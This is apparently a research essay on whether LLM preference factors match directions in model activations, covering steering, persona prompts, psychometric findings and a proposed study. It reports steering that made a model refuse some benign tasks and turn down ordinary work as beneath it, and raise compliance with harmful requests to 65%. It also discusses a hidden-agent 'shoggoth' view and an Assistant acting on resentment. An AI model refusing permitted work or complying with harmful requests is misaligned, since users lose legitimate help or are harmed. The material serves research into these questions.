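| Direction predicts and steers, readout follows the persona | A shared way of evaluating options for the active persona | The direction encodes obedience to the prompt, or marks the task to pick |
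| Direction predicts but doesn't steer | Information about preferences that the model may not use | Wrong layer, or a direction suited to reading but not to steering |
| Direction steers but doesn't predict, or lacks orderly structure | A way to change answers | Noisy scores or the wrong token position hide a real match |
| No direction found | Preferences that no single direction captures | Too few options, or too much noise in the factor |

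A fixed readout doesn't by itself show a fixed preference, because a detector of fraud-related content would also give the same readout under every persona. Steering along the detector's direction could also change choices by making a harmless task look fraudulent. The Assistant would then avoid the task and the evil persona would seek it out, as the fixed-preference account predicts. To separate the two explanations, researchers need options that share a subject but differ in value, such as writing a phishing email and detecting one. They also need to put the persona prompt before the task, as Gilg and colleagues did. In models like Gemma, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a persona prompt placed after the task couldn't change the readout on the task's tokens.

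A readout that follows the persona is closest to the Gemma result. It suggests that personas share machinery for evaluating tasks, but it doesn't show that they prefer the same tasks.

When a direction predicts choices without steering them, as on Qwen-3.5-122B, it may only record a choice made elsewhere in the model. In Gemma's late layers, for example, a probe still predicts preferences after edits have stopped affecting the choice. A direction that steers without predicting resembles the output-optimized value vectors, which changed answers but had almost none of the expected structure. A large steering effect can't make up for the missing structure, because many kinds of interference change what a model does.

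A model could have internal preferences even if researchers found no direction that matched them. Suppose a model prefers short factual tasks and long creative ones to short creative and long factual ones. If one coordinate encodes length and another encodes creativity, each as 1 or −1, the readout on any direction would be uncorrelated with utility. A nonlinear probe could still predict the utilities perfectly, so researchers should try one before concluding that the activations lack the information. If probes predicted utilities within each persona but no direction matched the shared factor, the model might evaluate options separately for each persona.

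### When a match reflects a way of answering

A factor and a direction can match because both reflect a habit of answering. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* illustrates this risk for factors. The researchers gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for humans, on topics such as personality, emotion, values and well-being. Each request contained one item and a response scale, and the model replied with a number. In the main condition, the prompt didn't say whether to answer as a human or as an AI.

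The researchers scored each questionnaire by the main pattern in the models' own answers, which gave scores for 50 models on 45 questionnaires. The first principal component explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores, and the second explained 12.0%. If the 45 scores were unrelated, the first would explain only about 8%. The first component correlated above 0.5 in absolute value with 32 of the questionnaires, including ones meant to measure different things. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score on this component, at −10.34, and Command-R7B had the highest, at 8.05. Models from the same company could score far apart, as Gemini-2.5-Flash (5.52) and Gemini-2.5-Pro (−7.54) did.

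The researchers call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" because it seems partly to measure how readily a model claims inner experience. Items that correlated positively with it tended to use words for bodily symptoms and distress, but wording explained only about 7% of the variation between items.

They also asked the models to answer as a typical human, and the variance between models' answers to an item fell by about 61%. Disagreement fell most on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also on items about persistence and appearance. A score that gave these items more weight correlated with the component at 0.864. That score and the component score use the same answers from the main condition, so the correlation is not independent confirmation.

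Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, and 289 of the items were usable. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with items that make the respondent look good. With all six properties in one regression, the standardized coefficients were 0.233 for inner life and −0.406 for social desirability. Together, the properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how items relate to the component.

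Some of it may come from the direction of the response scales. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations are from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, which normally uses a scale from 1 for "very true" to 4 for "very false". If the researchers kept that format, a high number means disagreement, and the result for "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit" would fit the inner-experience interpretation after all.

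In a third condition, the models answered as themselves, using whatever in their own processing best corresponded to each item. The first component still explained 41.3% of the variance. But when the researchers ranked the models by the weighted score in both conditions, the two rankings correlated at only 0.482. A similar dimension appeared under both prompts, but the models' positions on it changed considerably.

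Suppose someone finds a direction in one of these models that predicts the model's agreement with statements about feelings, and steering along it moves all 45 scores as the component would predict. The factor and the direction would match well. This match would show that the model has an adjustable tendency to claim experiences, but it would not show which tasks the model would choose.

Forced choices remove habits tied to a rating scale, but other habits can remain. For example, a habit of avoiding alarming words could produce both a shared factor and a matching direction. To test for this, a researcher could describe the same task in two ways, such as "defraud elderly people" and "sell elderly people pensions that you know will never pay out". If the model is avoiding fraud rather than the word "defraud", it should avoid the task under both descriptions.

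### Differences between models and differences within one

The Pinocchio dimension describes how models differ from one another, so it need not correspond to a direction inside any of them. Height, for example, distinguishes adults from one another but doesn't vary within one adult from day to day. If a model's answers express the same amount of inner experience in every context, there is no variation to train a probe on.

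Even when a trait varies inside a model, it may correlate with other traits differently there than it does across models. Suppose three models average 1, 2 and 3 on both warmth and caution. The two scores correlate perfectly across models, so they form one factor. But inside each model, a persona prompt that raises warmth by 0.5 might lower caution by 0.5. Steering along a direction for warmth could then lower caution, even though the two rise together across models.

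Psychologists face the same problem when they study people. *DTVEM-RE* (2026) cites Peter Molenaar's argument that conclusions about differences between people generally don't transfer to changes within a person. It also cites a study of 40 outpatients with anxiety or depression whose individual symptom networks differed substantially from the group's. *Idiographic Personality Gaussian Process for Psychological Assessment* (2024) reports a milder case, based on an average of 94 personality assessments from each of 93 students. In one cluster of students, agreeableness was more closely tied to extraversion than in the population.

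*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) finds five factors, including deference and verbosity, in answers to 240 items. The factors stayed almost identical when the researchers averaged each model's 15 runs, which removed all variation within models. They therefore reliably describe differences between models, but the averaged data can't show how any one model changes. For the same reason, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) estimates within-model and between-model effects separately when it tests whether self-reports predict behavior.

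To match a preference factor to a direction in a model's activations, researchers should derive the factor from that model's choices across many contexts. A factor derived by comparing different models can suggest what to look for, but researchers should still test each model separately.

### Does the preference vector encode obedience?

A persona prompt tells the model what to like, so a direction that encoded obedience to the prompt could track each persona's preferences without representing how good anything is. Gilg and colleagues give six replies to this objection.

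The paper's best evidence is that steering made the evil persona pick benign tasks, against its instructions. Steering also worked when the persona prompt was in an earlier message than the tasks. In that setup, steering only one task moved the chance of choosing it between 0.31 and 0.68, compared with 0.26 to 0.72 when the prompt and the tasks shared a message. But the earlier prompt was still in the model's context, so this result mainly shows that the prompt's position matters little.

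Two results from readouts also count against simple obedience. The probe succeeded with characters trained into Llama's weights, which had no persona prompt to obey, and with prompts that expressed conflicting preferences. However, the characters were still instructed to choose a task, and the conflicting preferences still came from a prompt.

The researchers also note that they trained the probe without a persona prompt. They acknowledge that this is an argument and not a result, because a feature for obedience could still correlate with what the Assistant likes.

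The last reply is that steering changes the Assistant, which has no persona prompt. On a scale from 1 to 10, its stated willingness to do a task ranged from 0 under negative steering to 12 under positive steering. Positive steering also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and negative steering made the model refuse some benign ones. This looks a lot like obedience to the user. The evidence against this interpretation is limited to a few qualitative examples in which strong positive steering made the model turn down ordinary work as beneath it.

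Gilg and colleagues say that their replies don't rule out every explanation based on instruction following or on how much a task stands out. One remaining explanation is a signal that means "pick this task". It would be high for tasks the active persona is inclined to do, and adding it to any task would make the model choose that task. Asking the model which task it would like *less* could test this. The model should name a steered task less often if steering made the task more attractive, but more often if steering only marked it for selection.

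### Who would have the preferences?

The results also bear on whether a model has preferences of its own or only those of the characters it plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, knowing what that character is like helps predict how an AI assistant will behave. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of a model's behavior this explains.

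On the "masked shoggoth" view, the model is an agent with its own goals that plays every persona. On the "operating system" view, the model is like a simulation engine with no goals, and all goal-directed behavior comes from the personas. The "router" view lies in between. A simple mechanism might switch to whichever persona keeps the user engaged, even if no persona has that goal.

These views suggest different results, though none strictly implies one. If there is an agent beneath the personas, its own preferences might influence all their choices, which would appear as a factor whose loadings have the same sign. On the operating-system view, the personas may share a way of evaluating options but need not agree about any option. Gilg and colleagues looked for an Assistant-like remainder in other personas' readouts and found nothing special about the Assistant. This counts against one version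 of the shoggoth view, but not against an agent whose preferences are quite different from the Assistant's, or one that sets its own preferences aside while it plays a role.

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which preferences seem to affect text outside the Assistant's reply. In a typical prompt, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task, with heads for a probability problem about dice and tails for a program for poisoning a city's water. The prompt ends partway through the user's message, at "it came up". The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, including some with the sides of the coin swapped, it favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

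This could come from an agent that prefers one outcome or from training that makes harmful text unlikely in any position. The same model changed the subject when the researchers gave it the start of instructions for making anthrax, with no dialogue around them. Another Claude model, given a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, treated the request as part of a data file, much as a base model might. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the matter. Steering on the two task descriptions before the coin flip would show whether the evaluation that guides the Assistant's choices also affects the predicted outcome.

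Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity would have the mental states if language models have any. Both also worked on the probing study. They consider three answers to be the strongest:

- *Virtual instance:* the mind is the model as it runs in a single conversation.
- *Instance-persona:* the mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active.
- *Model-persona:* the mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a persona, wherever that persona appears.

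Suppose that during a conversation the model gradually shifts from the Assistant to Aura, the character that believes it is conscious. On the virtual-instance view, the same mind has changed its character, while on the instance-persona view a new mind has replaced the old one. The model-persona view also treats Aura as a new mind in the conversation, but one that exists in other conversations too.

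Beckmann and Butlin cite the preference vector as an example of a representation that depends on the persona. They argue that more such findings would support the two persona views, while mental states that stay the same across personas would undermine them. The context test is therefore relevant, but it can't decide between the views, because a readout that changes with the persona also fits a single mind whose tastes have changed, as a person's might after a brain injury.

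In a small experiment on how a persona persists, they also had Qwen3-32B process a conversation in which it had become Aura, then edited the stored activations of its earlier replies to move them toward the Assistant. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a "language model". On twelve other questions, the edit lowered a judge's rating of how much the model resembled Aura from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The model therefore seems to recover its persona partly from its own earlier activations.

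In a second experiment, they kept the model's replies close to the Assistant while the user's messages stayed the same. This hardly affected the activations on the user's messages, which suggests that the persona is less active while the model reads than while it writes. That may help explain why the evil persona's reversal on harmful tasks appeared only at the end of the model's reply. Both experiments are preliminary, but they are a reason to take readouts from both the user's messages and the model's replies.

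### What the results could mean for welfare

Gilg and colleagues studied evaluative representations partly because some theories of consciousness treat them as necessary, but not sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad. The researchers didn't test consciousness or welfare, and they don't conclude that language models have such experiences.

They suggest that things can go well or badly for a being only if its preferences are broadly consistent, so personas are more likely than whole models to be such beings. Beckmann and Butlin make a similar argument. If this is right and personas' loadings have opposite signs, satisfying one persona's preferences could frustrate another's, and there would be no single answer to what "the model" wants. If personas share a core, people could take some preferences into account without first deciding which persona counts.

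Marks and colleagues offer a reason for concern that doesn't depend on consciousness. A model that has learned to portray the Assistant as human-like might also portray it as resentful of mistreatment, and the Assistant might then act on that resentment. They therefore recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. A model's claims about its feelings can matter for this practical concern even if they describe no real experience, but the Pinocchio dimension paper warns against using such claims as evidence of consciousness.

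### A decisive study

A study could test for a core and a matching direction together, starting with a model in which steering is known to work, such as Gemma-3-27B. It might use 400 tasks and 20 contexts, including personas, wordings and languages. Some personas should appear in two differently worded versions, because a persona's preferences should stay the same when its description is reworded. With 15 comparisons for each task, one run takes 3,000 choices per context. Repeating the run in every context to measure reliability would bring the total to 120,000 choices.

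The researchers would divide the tasks into two halves and compare tasks only within each half, so that the halves share no measurement errors. They would set aside four contexts and fit the factor to the first half of the tasks in the other 16. The fitted loadings should then predict the second run better than a simple baseline, such as each task's average utility across contexts. Similar loadings alone would not show that the factor is stable, because the similarity can come from an average that the patterns share. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* reports correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between patterns of persona effects before and after a rewording, but only 0.15 to 0.63 after removing the patterns' shared average.

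Next, they would use these loadings to compute option scores for the second half of the tasks:

f(i) = Σ λ(c) · z(i, c) / Σ λ(c)²

They would train a probe on these scores and also compute the difference in mean activations between high-scoring and low-scoring tasks. The activations should come from several contexts with large positive loadings, where the two accounts predict similar readouts. The readout test would use the first half of the tasks, which were not used to find the direction.

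The steering test would use the four contexts set aside earlier, ideally with loadings of about 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 when measured without steering. The researchers would steer 100 tasks from the first half and leave the other 100 as anchors, using a layer and strength chosen beforehand on different tasks. They would then elicit the choices again and refit the utilities and the factor.

Suppose the push is worth 1 unit of utility under the Assistant. The steered tasks' utilities should change as follows:

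| Loading of context | Fixed-preference account | Current-evaluation account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

The two accounts differ in how the change in an option's score after steering depends on the loading. A higher score alone would not distinguish them, because with the original loadings the formula above gives a rise of 1 on the fixed-preference account and 0.67 on the current-evaluation account. Changes of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, would mean that 40% of the push acts on fixed scores and 60% on the current evaluation.

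Any persona prompt might also weaken steering, as the smaller effects in Gilg and colleagues' six personas suggest. One of the four contexts should therefore be a persona with the Assistant's tastes, to measure that reduction.

The main controls address the rival explanations. The random directions used as controls should account for as much variation in the activations as the tested direction. Comparison probes should come from a text encoder and a different language model. The researchers should also repeat some steering trials, asking which task the model would like less. Under the Assistant, both accounts predict that the model will name the steered task less often. If the signal merely marks a task for selection, the model should name that task more often.

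The unsteered choices would show whether the model has a stable preference core. If the loadings were clearly positive in all 20 contexts and the factor explained much of the reliable variance, the model would have a core, at least across those contexts. A clearly negative loading would rule out a core that includes the whole factor, but some individual tasks could still rank the same for every persona, so the researchers should check for those too.

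The design would still miss preferences that affect which persona the model adopts, because the researchers assign the personas. To find those preferences, they would have to let the model adopt a persona on its own, for example in long conversations with no persona prompt, and record which personas it adopts and whether steering changes them.
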